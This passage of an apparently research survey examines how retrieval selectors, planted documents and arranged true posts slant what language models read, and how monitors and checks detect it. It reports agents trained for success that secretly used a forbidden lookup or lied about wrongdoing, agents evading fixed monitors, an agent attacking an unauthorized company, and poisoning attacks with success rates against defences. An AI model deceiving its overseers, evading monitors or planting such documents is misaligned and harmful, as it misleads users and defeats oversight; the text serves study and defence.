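Suppose two selectors for the online store are each tested on 100 questions. The honest one leads to 80 right answers, but shoppers approve of only 75 answers because mixed reviews look unconvincing. The slanted one leads to 60 right answers, and shoppers approve of 90. Approval is therefore 5 too low as a count of right answers for the honest selector and 30 too high for the slanted one. These errors differ by 35, which outweighs the loss of 20 right answers, so training on approval would choose the slanted selector.

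Li and colleagues trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks:

- In a role-play, the agent has a private work log that describes its own wrongdoing, such as leaving a security hole in a client's code. The client, who knows only the consequences, asks what happened.
- In a search task, the agent answers factual questions and must cite its sources. It can also call an "Insider Lookup" that returns the correct answer, although the instructions forbid this.
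- In a shopping task, the agent buys a product that matches a request. Two forbidden tools make this much easier.

During training, an automatic judge gave the approval reward in the role-play, and fixed rules scored the other tasks on whether the answer or product was right. No people rated the agents. The search task therefore rewarded a correct answer regardless of where it came from.

The figures below are for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, in that order. The last column shows the remedy Li and colleagues propose.

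| Measure | Before training | Trained for success | Trained with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play: deception (%) | 88 / 81 / 69 | 93 / 77 / 31 | 6 / 9 / 7 |
| Search: used the forbidden lookup (%) | 0.2 / 0.9 / 0.1 | 99.7 / 99.9 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Search: used it and hid this (%) | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0 | 14.6 / 7.4 / 5.2 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Shopping: forbidden calls per purchase task | 5.2 / 1.5 / 1.4 | 1.0 / 1.1 / 1.2 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

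Li and colleagues overstate their result when they write that training for success drove deception to nearly 100 per cent on all three tasks. The claim fits the search task if every use of the forbidden lookup counts as deception, but in most cases the agent named the lookup among its sources, so it broke the rule openly. The smaller figure, 5 to 15 per cent, is closer to a measure of deception in the ordinary sense, because it counts cases where the agent presented the forbidden answer as the result of a normal search. A reader would have taken that answer for evidence from the web.

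In the role-play, the only task with an approval reward, deception rose slightly for Gemma, fell slightly for the smaller Qwen model and fell by more than half for the larger one, although the margins of error are wide. The judge's score rose sharply for all three. So this judge did not reliably reward deception, even though it often failed to penalize it.

The judge also received the whole transcript, including the private log and the agent's reasoning. Li and colleagues argue that it still could not always tell an honest account from a subtle evasion. Similarly, the hurried evaluators whom Wen and colleagues studied had the passage but not the time to read it. So giving a judge the full pool may not help much if the judge cannot use it.

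### A monitor that learns along with the agent

Their remedy adds two models. A monitor reads the whole record and either reports a deception or states that it found none. A report must quote both what the agent did and the evidence against it, and explain how they conflict. A frozen verifier first checks that both quotations appear word for word in the record. It then judges whether they support the accusation and scores the report from −1 to 1.

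The monitor's reward is this score, so it loses by making false accusations. The agent's reward is

*R* = task score − λ × max(score, 0)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. On tasks scored from 0 to 1, a fully confirmed deception can never be profitable if λ is above 1. The monitor receives more updates than the agent, which helps it keep up when the agent finds new ways to avoid detection.

With this arrangement, the agents stopped using the forbidden lookup and answered 38 to 47 per cent of the questions correctly by permitted means, up from 16 to 33 per cent before training. In the shopping task, 67 to 86 per cent of purchases succeeded without forbidden tools, up from none before training. A monitor with 3 billion parameters controlled the 8-billion-parameter agent about as well.

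Fixed monitors were much less reliable. When they froze their monitor, Li and colleagues found that the three agents used the forbidden lookup in 48, 97 and 25 per cent of the search episodes. Li and colleagues explain that an agent tries many wordings, and once a deceptive wording gets past a fixed monitor, training makes that wording more common.

The monitor is a kind of selector, since it picks quotations from a record and is rewarded based on the verifier's reaction. The requirement to quote word for word was essential. Without that check, the verifier accepted about half of the unsound reports, and the agent went back to using the lookup almost every time. The verifier also has the full record, so it can see what the monitor left out. A shopper shown three genuine reviews gets accurate quotations but can't see which reviews were left out.

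### How the results compare with the persuasion model

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor doesn't help the judge, because the wrong convictions offset the correct ones. Something similar may have happened with the RACE sentences, though Perez and colleagues do not report how often people were right when the assigned answer was wrong. If people who rejected a wrong assigned answer chose among the other options in the same proportions as people who saw no sentence, everyone shown a sentence for a wrong answer would have been right about 43 per cent of the time on average. Average accuracy across all four selectors, one of which supported the right answer, would then be about 51 per cent, compared with 52.5 per cent for people who saw no sentence and 82.3 per cent for people who had the full passage.

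On this estimate, a sentence from a selector with a randomly assigned target gave the reader no benefit on average, and a reader who always faces a selector with a wrong target would lose nearly ten points. The resemblance to the prosecutor's case may be a coincidence, because the prosecutor designs the investigation so that the judge is only just willing to convict, whereas these selectors pushed as hard as they could.

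The averaging rule fits the results less well. A receiver who knows that the sender will argue for the claim whether or not it is true should not become more favourable on average, but Cheng and You's receivers did. Mistral's support rose by an average of 1.81 points over three rounds with DeepSeek-R1, although the prompt stated that the sender had designed its message to influence the receiver. The prompt also stated that the sender uses information objectively, which may have weakened the warning. Support for an opinion is also not quite a probability, so this result is only suggestive.

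Cheng and You find better agreement with theory on prior beliefs. The theory predicts little persuasion when the receiver is firmly opposed or already convinced, and their senders generally gained most when the receiver's initial confidence in the claim was medium to high. But a reader who ignored the sender's selection of evidence would show much the same pattern. One favourable review of the vacuum cleaner multiplies the odds by 7/3, which raises a belief of 50 per cent to 70 per cent, but one of 5 per cent only to 11 per cent and one of 95 per cent only to 98 per cent. The pattern therefore cannot show that the sender had found the kind of policy the theory describes.

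The evidence on partial disclosure is weaker still. Cheng and You compare the wording of successive messages and find that larger models repeat themselves less as the conversation goes on. They take this as a sign of adaptive disclosure, but the comparison only measures variety. A sender can vary its messages while inventing all of them or withholding nothing.

In the theory, the sender concedes some cases to stay credible, as the prosecutor did. Cheng and You's sender must always argue for the claim, and a selector in the RACE experiment always quotes in favour of its own option, so neither could have learned to concede a case. A frozen reader would also not have rewarded them for conceding.

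The clearest partial disclosure in these experiments is in the role-play, where agents could choose how much to admit. Some trained agents confessed to a malicious act but said it was an honest mistake. The confession probably made the rest of their story easier to believe, but unlike the prosecutor, these agents also lied.

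## Poisoned and slanted documents from outside

Slant in the context can come from outsiders as well as from a selector and its reward. An outsider can influence the reader without access to either model, by adding documents to the pool. Many retrieval systems collect text automatically from forums, encyclopaedias and social media, so a rival of the vacuum cleaner's maker could publish a page about failing batteries and wait for the system to collect it.

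### Two hurdles

A planted document works only if the search returns it and the reader then believes it. The attacker's chance of success is therefore a product:

*P*(success) = *P*(search returns the document) × *P*(reader adopts its claim once it is there)

In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), an early attack that later work usually uses as a baseline, the attacker cleared both hurdles. The attacker had no access to the models, but knew the exact question and planted five texts for it. On Natural Questions, the system then gave the attacker's answer 97 per cent of the time, although the pool held nearly 2.7 million other texts. Neither paraphrasing nor a filter for unnatural wording was enough to stop the attack.

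Outsiders rarely know the exact words a user will type. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who doesn't know the questions, the models or the contents of the pool, and who can add only one document. The attacker's software starts from a genuine document, changes a claim in it, and revises the text using feedback from stand-in models. Half of a draft's score depends on how well it matches questions that people might ask. The other half is a target reward, applied to writing a document instead of choosing one. It depends on whether a stand-in reader repeats the false claim after seeing the draft next to the genuine document.

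They ran 1,000 trials on each of three collections. In each trial, a search returned five documents for GPT-4o mini to read. On biomedical articles, the search returned the planted document in 75.7 per cent of trials, and the model adopted the false claim in 78.3 per cent of those, which multiplies to an overall success rate of about 59 per cent. The corresponding figures were 99.7, 95.8 and about 96 per cent on financial reports, and 100, 74.8 and about 75 per cent on news events.

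These figures depend on a language model judging whether an answer repeats the false claim. An older automatic measure put the reader's adoption rates much lower, at 10 to 62 per cent, but on the news collection it agreed with human labels far less closely than the language model did.

The attack was much weaker when one document had to change the answers to many questions about the same source, with overall rates of only 16 to 19 per cent.

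A natural defence is to give the reader more documents, so that genuine ones outnumber the planted one. Chen and colleagues tried this on the biomedical articles. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Documents the reader gets | Planted document is among them | Reader adopts its claim when it is | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59% |
| 10 | 85.9% | 68.1% | 58% |
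| 20 | 95.1% | 62.8% | 60% |

The reader resisted the planted document more often when it saw more genuine documents. But a longer list was also more likely to include the planted document, and the two effects cancelled out almost exactly. The added resistance would have helped only if a selector had then removed the planted document from the longer list.

Defences that look for suspicious text did little. GPT-4o mini, used as a detector, caught only 2.6 per cent of the planted documents, but every document from two older attacks that produce garbled text. Rewriting the documents before the reader saw them lowered the adoption rate only from 78.3 to 74.4 per cent, which is unsurprising, since a faithful rewrite keeps the false claim.

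### Ten documents that do not look alike

An attacker can also plant enough documents to dominate the context, which is the main idea of *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The attacker knows the question and the correct answer but not the models, and plants ten documents per question. Each trial covered 100 questions, so the attacker planted 1,000 documents, at most 0.037 per cent of the pool.

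Ten texts that push one false answer tend to resemble each other, and many older attacks also copy the user's question into each text so that the search finds it. Defences exploit both patterns. CamoDocs leaves the question out, mixes each false claim with ordinary background, and alters the wording so that the ten texts look different to software.

The table shows how often two recent commercial models gave the attacker's answer on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents.

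| Defence | PoisonedRAG, GPT-5.4-mini | CamoDocs, GPT-5.4-mini | CamoDocs, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop documents that repeat the question | 9.2% | 75.5% | 72.2% |
| Drop statistical outliers | 62.2% | 75.7% | 72.2% |
| Ask a language model to filter | 62.8% | 70.0% | 67.7% |
| Re-order by relevance and keep the best | 61.3% | 56.8% | 45.3% |
| Split up the documents and vote | 60.4% | 69.4% | 63.7% |
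| RobustRAG | 52.4% | 61.3% | 56.2% |
| TrustRAG | 5.6% | 23.9% | 8.3% |

RobustRAG, which processes the retrieved passages and then combines the outputs, assumes that fewer than half of them are malicious. Ten planted documents per question break that assumption. (Readers built to resist poisoning are a subject for a later section.)

TrustRAG did best. It removes tight clusters of similar documents, as well as documents that contradict what the model learned in training. The second rule lowers accuracy whenever that training doesn't help with the question. Jung and colleagues tested this with a smaller model on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented events, with no attack under way. TrustRAG threw out 91 per cent of the retrieved documents, so the defence works mostly by withholding documents from the model. Accuracy fell from 29.1 to 5.8 per cent, close to the 3.3 per cent the model scored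 with no documents at all.

CamoDocs is less formidable than it looks in the table. On Natural Questions, it succeeded an average of 32 to 35 per cent of the time across the seven defences, depending on the reader, compared with 42 to 46 per cent for PoisonedRAG. Its advantage over PoisonedRAG there is that no single filter that takes little compute stops it. A person would also notice something wrong with the texts. A sample about a musician mentions a "Snapchat County scene" and "PowerShell Syndrome".

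### Whether a selector filters planted documents or favours them

A selector chooses which search results the reader sees, so it could remove planted documents that the search returns. It could also favor them, because an accuracy reward teaches it to pick documents that readers act on, and planted documents are written to be acted on.

The closest evidence comes from rerankers. A reranker reads the question together with each document the search returned, scores the pair, and keeps the few documents that score highest. It is a selector in the sense used here, but developers train it on relevance, without running a reader. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tuned two small rerankers on ordinary documents, with no examples of attacks. They then measured how often Llama 3 8B gave the attacker's answer on Natural Questions.

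| What the attacker plants | No reranker | First reranker | Second reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order to give a certain answer | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| PoisonedRAG texts | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| Plain false text | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |

Accuracy without an attack also rose, from 33.4 to 37.4 and 41.4 per cent. The rerankers were good at rejecting text with an odd form but poor at rejecting text that was merely false. Without a reranker, plain disinformation was the weakest attack, but with one it was about as strong as PoisonedRAG.

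The result also depends on a precaution that Yang and colleagues took. Before scoring, they added the user's question to every candidate, so a planted text gained nothing by containing it. Jung and colleagues describe no such step. In their tests with GPT-5.4-mini, copying the question into the CamoDocs texts raised the attack's success rate against a reranker from 56.8 to 65.1 per cent, because the reranker scored the planted documents as more relevant when they contained the question.

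Attackers can also exploit better-founded preferences. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) observes that rerankers tend to favour self-contained passages that explicitly answer the question. These qualities are useful in a genuine document, but an attacker can imitate them. Yang and colleagues wrote false texts to suit such preferences and report that the texts got past the reranker, even when the attacker planted only one.

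Other results lie in between. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) planted fluent texts, and a reranker reduced the share that reached the top ten from 84.6 to 73.2 per cent. Larger rerankers reduced it to about 68 per cent. The attack still succeeded 41.5 per cent of the time against a reranker combined with a second search method. An attacker also doesn't need a copy of the selector they are targeting. *VerTox* (2026) trained a model to write such documents using feedback from one fairly weak search model, and the documents also worked on stronger search models, rerankers and a commercial product.

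None of these experiments trained the selector on a reader's answers, so we can only reason about what an accuracy reward would add. Suppose that the reader answers 90 per cent of questions correctly when given documents that state an answer directly, and 70 per cent when given less direct ones. A selector trained on a clean pool will learn to prefer the direct documents. If attackers then plant a convincing and equally direct false document for a share *p* of the questions, the average reward for keeping that preference is 0.9 × (1 − *p*). This stays above the 0.7 for choosing less direct documents until *p* passes about 22 per cent. Attackers who target only a handful of valuable questions would barely change the average reward, so even continued training on the poisoned pool would leave the preference in place.

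The selector could do better if it could tell planted documents from genuine ones. An accuracy reward would teach it to do so if the training questions included enough attacks with known correct answers, though it might not learn to spot kinds of attack that were missing from its training. A target reward would not teach it to filter out planted documents, because one that supports the target is the best choice in the pool under that reward.

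Research has concentrated on attacks. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 135 studies and found 42 attacks that work mainly by planting content, but only four defences that work mainly on the collection itself, for example by tracking where each document came from. Most of the other defences look for anomalies later in the process, so they can miss planted documents that are fluent and fit the collection.

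### True posts that suggest a rumour

All these attacks need a false statement, which a good enough fact-checker could in principle find. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't need one. The researchers, most of them at the University of Liverpool, had language models arrange true information so that readers would infer a rumour.

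Their material comes from Twitter posts about six news events of 2014 and 2015, including the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, the siege of a Sydney café and the Germanwings crash. They used 1,090 rumours as targets and, as evidence, 4,950 posts labelled as true or as ordinary reporting. They did not allow posts that stated the target rumour outright.

GPT-4.1-mini played a writer, an editor and a director. The writer chose evidence and drafted an account that made the rumour plausible without asserting it. The editor cut the draft into short posts and ordered them. The director checked each post against the records, scored how strongly the posts together seemed to support the rumour, and sent weak drafts back. The posts then appeared under several invented accounts.

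The readers were 14 language models. Each read the posts without knowing the rumour and wrote a report on what had happened. It was then told the rumour and judged whether the posts supported it. Every model did this five times per rumour.

One of the rumours was that Ahmed Merabet, a police officer, was the first victim of the *Charlie Hebdo* attack. The seven posts led a reader there in stages:

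1. The attack begins.
2. Merabet is at the scene, and there is a confrontation.
3. A hashtag with his name spreads.
4. Reports confirm that he has died.

Each stage is true, but none gives the order in which people died. The reader inferred this from the order of the posts, concluding that Merabet had died first because he appeared early in the account. It noted that the "timeline suggests early encounter" and had given its initial report a confidence of 0.92. All five runs accepted the rumour, and so did a separate model that reviewed them.

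A sceptical receiver in a disclosure game would ask why none of the seven posts said that Merabet was the first to die, if that were true. The readers here instead filled in the missing statement themselves.

Overall acceptance exceeded 65 per cent in 12 of the 14 models. It was highest for Claude 3 Haiku (91.5 per cent) and lowest for Claude Haiku 4.5 (42.4 per cent), the newest model in the test. Size had no consistent effect. Among the GPT-4.1 models, the largest had the lowest acceptance (65.9 per cent, against 85.5 for the smallest), but among the Qwen2.5 models, the smallest did (55.4 per cent, against 71.9 for the largest). Asking two models to reason step by step raised their acceptance slightly, by 3 and 7 points.

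Checking the answers by majority vote did not help much either. When the researchers counted a rumour as accepted only if at least three of the five runs accepted it, the acceptance rate was still 59.6 to 75.0 per cent, depending on the family of models. This is to be expected, because voting corrects errors when each voter is usually right. If five readers each independently accept a rumour with probability 0.7, a majority will accept it 84 per cent of the time.

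With a reviewing model that saw the posts and all five reports, acceptance of the rumours was 57.7 to 69.5 per cent. The reviewer was the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which had accepted 76.8 per cent of the rumours as a reader, so a better reviewer might have caught more.

To find out what made the posts effective, Hu and colleagues removed parts of the procedure for the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours.

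| Procedure | Rumours accepted |
|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% |
| Without the editor's ordering | 69.7% |
| Without the director's revisions | 63.5% |
| One model, one prompt | 26.8% |

The method takes its name from montage, the film technique in which the order of shots suggests a meaning that no single shot has. Ordering accounts for only about 7 points, and repeated revision matters more. The large drop in the last row reflects many changes at once, including far fewer calls to the model. Much of the danger therefore seems to come from trying versions until one scores well, which is also how a selector is trained.

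Several features of the experiment make the acceptance rates look worse than they would be in use. The readers saw only the arranged posts, so the experiment assumed that the attacker already controlled what they read. When the researchers inserted the single most influential post into ordinary reporting, it did not reliably raise belief in the rumour. (A post's influence is also different from its quality as evidence, which matters for testing contexts.) The readers also had to answer true or false and could not say that the posts were merely suggestive. The models made better decisions in a later part of the study, which added an "uncertain" option and warnings from a monitor.

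Some sets of posts also come close to stating the rumour. For the claim that the gunman in the Ottawa shooting was a convert to Islam, the draft says reports mentioned a conversion, so accepting the claim takes only a small step. Some of the rumours were unverified rather than false, so accepting one always meant failing to notice that support was missing, but it wasn't necessarily a factual mistake.

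Even so, the method would get past a defence that checks documents one at a time. It also differs from plain cherry-picking, because the reader sees the facts but not how they are related. A selector could produce the same effect by accident if it put two unrelated true passages next to each other.

Models sometimes supply such links even when nobody has arranged the evidence. Hu and colleagues describe an incident that Anthropic reported in September 2026. During a cybersecurity exercise, a Claude agent mistook a real company for one of its authorized targets because the company's name resembled the fictional target's and its systems were reachable from the exercise network. Both observations were correct, but neither showed that anyone had authorized an attack.

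### Publishers who write for AI search

Most people who try to influence a reader model want to sell something, not spread rumours. When an AI search engine answers a question directly, users have less reason to click on links, so a page gains visitors and customers mainly if the engine draws on it and cites it. Rewriting pages for this purpose is called generative engine optimization, after search engine optimization, the older practice of tuning pages for search rankings.

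*Beyond Keywords* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much influence a publisher might gain by rewriting a page. It describes a group of language-model agents that repeatedly revise a page, insert it among competing search results, and score its influence on the answer. The test set has more than 1,000 articles and 5,000 questions. A judge model's average score for how far the page dominated the answer rose from 4.88 to 8.82. Keyword stuffing, a classic search-optimization trick, reached only 5.05, and adding quotations, the best of the simple methods, reached 6.02.

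These gains probably overstate how well the method works, because the agents revised each page to score well with the same kind of judge that later graded it. One of the scores is for faithfulness, but it measures whether the answer represents the page correctly, so a page full of invented statistics could score very well on it.

Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, ask what happens when publishers and search engines keep responding to each other. In their model, each page *i* has a quality *q*ᵢ and an amount of manipulation *m*ᵢ, meaning style that is there to attract citations. The engine gives the page a score

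*v*ᵢ = β*q*ᵢ − α*m*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ

where β is the weight on quality, α is the strength of the engine's penalty for manipulation, and *b*ᵢ is noise. The page's chance of a citation is exp(*v*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*v*ⱼ) over all the pages. If two pages are otherwise equal, α is 1, and one has one unit more manipulation, that page gets 27 per cent of the citations and the other 73 per cent.

The engine would like a strong penalty, but good pages may use the same style as manipulative ones. Let ρ be the correlation between quality and manipulation. Near a settled state of the game, Xu and colleagues find that the engine's best penalty is above zero only if

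*B* > μβρσ_qσ_m

Here *B* is how quickly a stronger penalty reduces citations to the rewritten pages, μ is the harm done by demoting good pages by mistake, and the two σ's measure how much quality and manipulation vary between pages. As ρ rises, the condition gets harder to meet, and past some point the engine does best not to penalize manipulation at all. For example, if every careful seller also hires someone to polish its pages, polish is no longer a useful warning sign.

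Manipulation enters the formula only through the penalty and never wins a page any citations, so the formula doesn't explain why publishers manipulate. Xu and colleagues rely on simulations for that. In one, a program rewrote product pages over five rounds, and the engine's prompt included a warning about manipulation. After the early rounds, the rewritten pages were worse than the originals because unsupported claims and made-up details had accumulated. The engine's answers were less useful throughout than they would have been without the rewriting.

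The proposed remedy is to reward publishers for something users want. The engine compares the old and new versions of a page and counts the facts that the old version supports and the new version makes clearer. It subtracts credit for these facts, up to a cap, from the page's suspicion score, then places less suspicious pages earlier in the context. A rewritten page for earbuds earns credit for the eight-hour battery life, the sweat resistance and the weight of each bud, but not for the phrase "industry-leading". Across three sets of questions and three answering models, this method beat the best existing defence by an average of 12.1 percentage points on a score that combines resistance to manipulation with usefulness.

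The incentive is sensible, and unlike a pure penalty, it gives an honest seller a way to gain. But "supported" means supported by the seller's own earlier page. If that page exaggerated the battery life, the seller earns credit for displaying the exaggeration more prominently. A seller with an accurate page can still earn full credit for three real strengths while omitting that the earbuds keep losing their connection.

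## Testing whether a context informs, and rewarding it for doing so

The earbuds page lists three real strengths but doesn't mention the lost connections. It would pass any check of its individual sentences, and a slanted context can too. To find the slant, a developer has to compare the context with something outside it: the answer the reader gives after seeing the whole pool, other readers' answers, the documents the selector left out, or a list of the facts needed to answer the question.

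### Influence and support

One way to judge a document is to remove it and see how far the reader's belief moves. Hu and colleagues did this with posts that had led models to accept a rumour, measuring belief by the odds that a model would answer "true". For each of six models, they found the post that raised those odds most when the model read it alone. Deleting that post from the full set left the odds about 15 times lower, on average, than deleting another post at random. Deleting the chosen post reversed a "true" verdict in 15.5 per cent of the 223 sets of posts, compared with 4.8 per cent for random deletion.

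The method found the posts that influenced the reader, but none of those posts showed that the rumour was true. To test whether valid evidence affects the reader differently, the researchers built small artificial worlds in which they knew every fact. The same software then wrote accounts whose conclusions did follow from the posts. The researchers measured how much the effect on belief varied from post to post, and set a threshold that only a tenth of the sets of short, plain statements exceeded. Between 81 and 100 per cent of the valid accounts exceeded it, as did a high proportion of the misleading ones. Decisive and merely suggestive documents can both change a reader's belief a great deal, so the size of the change cannot distinguish them.

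Hu and colleagues therefore built a monitor that uses a language model to label each post by whether it would prove the claim if accurate, only makes the claim plausible, counts against it, or is irrelevant. The monitor raises a warning when the posts strongly promote a claim but none of them would prove it. It did so for 91.1 per cent of the rumour sets and 4.4 per cent of ordinary reports in date order. When four readers received its assessment, their share of correct decisions rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

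The monitor looks for proof in each post separately, without combining them. When the researchers arranged posts in the same way around claims that were not rumours, the monitor found a supporting post in only 38.8 per cent of the sets. It would find no support in the twelve battery reviews, because no single review can show how long that model's battery usually lasts.

### Comparing the answer with the whole pool

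A developer can run the reader twice, once on the context and once on the whole pool, and compare the answers. The reader answers "yes" after three favourable reviews of the vacuum cleaner but "no" after all twelve, so the comparison exposes the slant. But it would also flag the two recent articles in the museum example, even though they corrected the reader's mistake, and it would pass the bare note saying that the battery does not last.

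An unchanged answer is also weak evidence that the context kept what mattered. *SELD* (Lei and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a US travel guide containing the sentence "Drive on the right". After a compressor removes the sentence, one reader still answers "the right" because that is its default, so the comparison does not detect the loss. A second reader, with a different default, answers "the left" from the same shortened guide.

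Lei and Liu call this silent evidence loss, and it is common. In their development data, they deleted a supporting sentence and, separately, an equally long sentence that annotators had not marked as support. In 63 to 78 per cent of these paired deletions, neither one changed the answer. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several linked facts, the reader still gave 18 to 22 per cent of its correct answers when its context was labelled as insufficient to answer the question.

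Their detector, SELD, uses the answers that the reader did not give. Before a model writes its first word, it assigns a score to every word fragment it knows. SELD compares these scores under the original and the shortened text:

SELD = 1 − correlation between the two sets of scores

Suppose a reader scores "right", "left", "centre" and "both" at 10, 2, 1 and 3 with the full guide, and at 10, 8, 1 and 1 after the cut. "Right" still wins, but the correlation between the two sets of scores is only about 0.70, so SELD is 0.30. If the cut had instead halved all four scores, the reader would be less confident, but the pattern would be the same and SELD would be 0.

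The table compares SELD with other checks. The first column gives the percentage of pairs in which each check identified the context that had lost the supporting sentence, even though neither deletion changed the answer. The second shows how well each check detects contexts that made the reader lose a correct answer. In both columns, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Check | Lost evidence, same answer | Lost answer |
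|---|---|---|
| Compare the two answers | 50.0 | 97–98 |
| Drop in the original answer's probability | 53.9 | 81–84 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 70.3 | 81–83 |
| SELD | 82.7 | 72–79 |

Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is dominated by the most likely words. SELD gets its signal from less likely words, and its success rate hardly changed when Lei and Liu ignored the 1,000 most likely word fragments. It is best to use SELD together with a plain comparison of answers, since each is good at detecting what the other misses.

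SELD requires the original text and the reader's scores, which rules out many commercial models. It also still measures movement. Lei and Liu compared supporting sentences with sentences not marked as support, but did not test sentences that argue for a wrong answer. Deleting such a sentence might change the pattern just as much, so a high SELD value would not show that the lost text was good evidence.

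### Trying other readers

If a selector has learned a private code or a quirk of one reader, a second reader should not respond to it, just as an independent reader could barely interpret the single-pixel code for images. Other readers can also reveal when a context has lost evidence. Lei and Liu studied cases where deleting a supporting sentence left one model's answer unchanged. In 6 of 10 pairings of models from different families, that deletion changed the other model's answer more often than the control deletion did. But they could establish a drop in the second model's score in only one pairing.

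Agreement among readers is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because readers can all repeat a plainly stated answer or share a weakness, as the readers of the arranged rumour posts did.

A selector can itself make readers agree. In *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) had a panel of readers answer the same questions twice, once with the original passages and once with a single stored, compressed version. On 500 questions from HotpotQA, the weakest of 20 readers scored 31.8 points below the strongest with the original passages. With text from RECOMP, a compressor trained on HotpotQA, the gap between them shrank to 7.8 points, as the weakest reader gained 23.8 points and the strongest lost 0.2.

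Average accuracy did not reveal this, because it rose by 7.4 points. EXIT, a compressor that keeps or drops whole sentences, raised the average by only 1.7 points but preserved 83.6 per cent of the gap. The size of the effect is uncertain (for RECOMP, the share of the gap that survived could be between 0 and 38 per cent), but the gap shrank with every compressor and question set tested.

The averages combine answers that compression corrected with answers it made wrong, and the balance differed for each reader. The gap is probably smaller because HotpotQA mixes useful paragraphs with distracting ones. The strong reader could already ignore the distractions, so a compressor that removes them helps it less, and may also remove details that only the strong reader would have used. When weak and strong readers agree on a context, it is therefore worth also giving each of them the whole pool. If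 the strong reader does better with the pool, the context has left out something it could use.

### Reading what the selector left out

A developer can also give the rejected documents to a reader. The table shows how strongly a selection-naive reader would believe the battery lasts after reading each choice of three reviews, and after reading the nine left over.

| Context | Belief from the context | Belief from the other nine |
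|---|---|---|
| Three favourable reviews | 93% | 0.3% |
| Two complaints, one favourable review | 30% | 7% |
| Three complaints | 7% | 30% |

When the context contains three favourable reviews, the remainder contains eight complaints and one favourable review, so the two contradict each other. The code that sends only a text's first or last word would also fail this test, because the real evidence stays in the remainder.

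But the roughly proportionate sample in the second row also looks bad if the developer checks only whether the remainder predicts the answer. The nine leftover reviews point to "no" more strongly than the three selected ones because there are more of them. In a large pool with many documents on the same point, the remainder will nearly always predict the answer, however good the context is. A contradiction between the remainder and the context is a better warning sign. If the selector rewrites its sources, the remainder is hard to define.

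### Checking that every needed fact survived

The last comparison does not involve a reader at all. Someone lists the facts that a question requires, and a judge checks whether the context contains each of them. Man, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *KEEP-Bench*, built 4,102 cases for this, in which a compressor has to shorten a text without losing certain facts:

- Some questions have two valid readings. A question about a party's seats in "Virelia" could mean the Republic of Virelia, where it has 175, or the Federal State of Virelia, where it has 210. The context needs the facts for both.
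- Some facts hold only under a condition. A region has 45,000 species of wildlife according to one survey from last century, while other surveys give other numbers.
- Some questions have several valid answers, but the text covers one or more of them at length and gives each of the others a single sentence.

A context passes only if it retains every required fact. The table gives the percentage of contexts that passed. The last two columns cover answers that get a single sentence, in scientific questions and in questions about regional rules.

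| Compressor | Two readings | Condition | Science | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.6 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.8 | 70.0 | 45.5 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.9 | 37.0 | 60.3 | 22.6 |
| EXIT | 3.0 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 7.6 |

Gemma did best overall, at 66.8 per cent. The original texts averaged only about 3,100 tokens, and the prompts for the general models explained what to preserve. Specialized compressors such as EXIT all stayed below 10 per cent overall. BRIEF-Pro, a compressor that writes summaries, often kept the evidence for one reading or viewpoint and dropped the rest. This can have the same effect as cherry-picking, though nobody had trained the models to slant anything. Man and colleagues also found that models were usually more likely to keep evidence from earlier in the text.

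The judge was GPT-5.2, which agreed with people on 93 per cent of individual facts. If its errors are independent, it will judge every fact correctly in only about three-quarters of cases with four facts, so a verdict on a single context is much less reliable than the averages.

Man and colleagues also measured how losing evidence affects a reader's answers. They took 200 questions with two valid interpretations and asked GPT-5.2 for both answers. It got both right for 94.0 per cent of the questions when it read the original texts, 96.0 per cent when it read compressed texts that kept every fact, and 11.5 per cent when it read compressed texts that had lost at least one fact.

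A difference in the questions explains the apparent conflict with Lei and Liu, who found that answers often stay correct when evidence is lost. These 200 questions used fictional names, so the reader could not rely on memory, and half of the evidence was not enough for both answers. The comparison is imperfect because the sample included only questions that some compressor had handled without loss, and the two compressed texts often came from different compressors. It still suggests that a developer can make an accuracy test much more sensitive to lost evidence by using invented facts and questions that need all of them.

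Checking a context against a list of facts detects omissions but not additions. A context that contained every fact and also stated the answer would pass, and so would one whose order suggested a false connection, as the posts about Ahmed Merabet did. Someone also has to read the whole pool to draw up the list.

### Penalizing useful text left behind

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* turns the test of rejected text into a training penalty, known as complement control. While the reader learns to classify a text from the selected words, a third model learns to classify it from the words left out. The selector tries to help the reader and hinder the third model. It minimizes

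*L*_context + λ × max(*L*_context − *L*_rest + *h*, 0)

plus penalties for selecting too many words or too many separate pieces. *L*_context is the reader's error, *L*_rest is the third model's error, λ is a weight, and *h* is the margin by which the second error should exceed the first. If the reader's error is 0.1, the third model's is 0.2 and *h* is 0.3, the term after λ is 0.2. It disappears once the third model's error reaches 0.4.

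The researchers applied the penalty to their selector that predicts the label before it chooses words.

| Task | Penalty | Accuracy from the selected words | Accuracy from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | No | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| | Yes | 85.3% | 73.6% |
| Relations between two words | No | 75.2% | 56.6% |
| | Yes | 76.2% | 29.1% |

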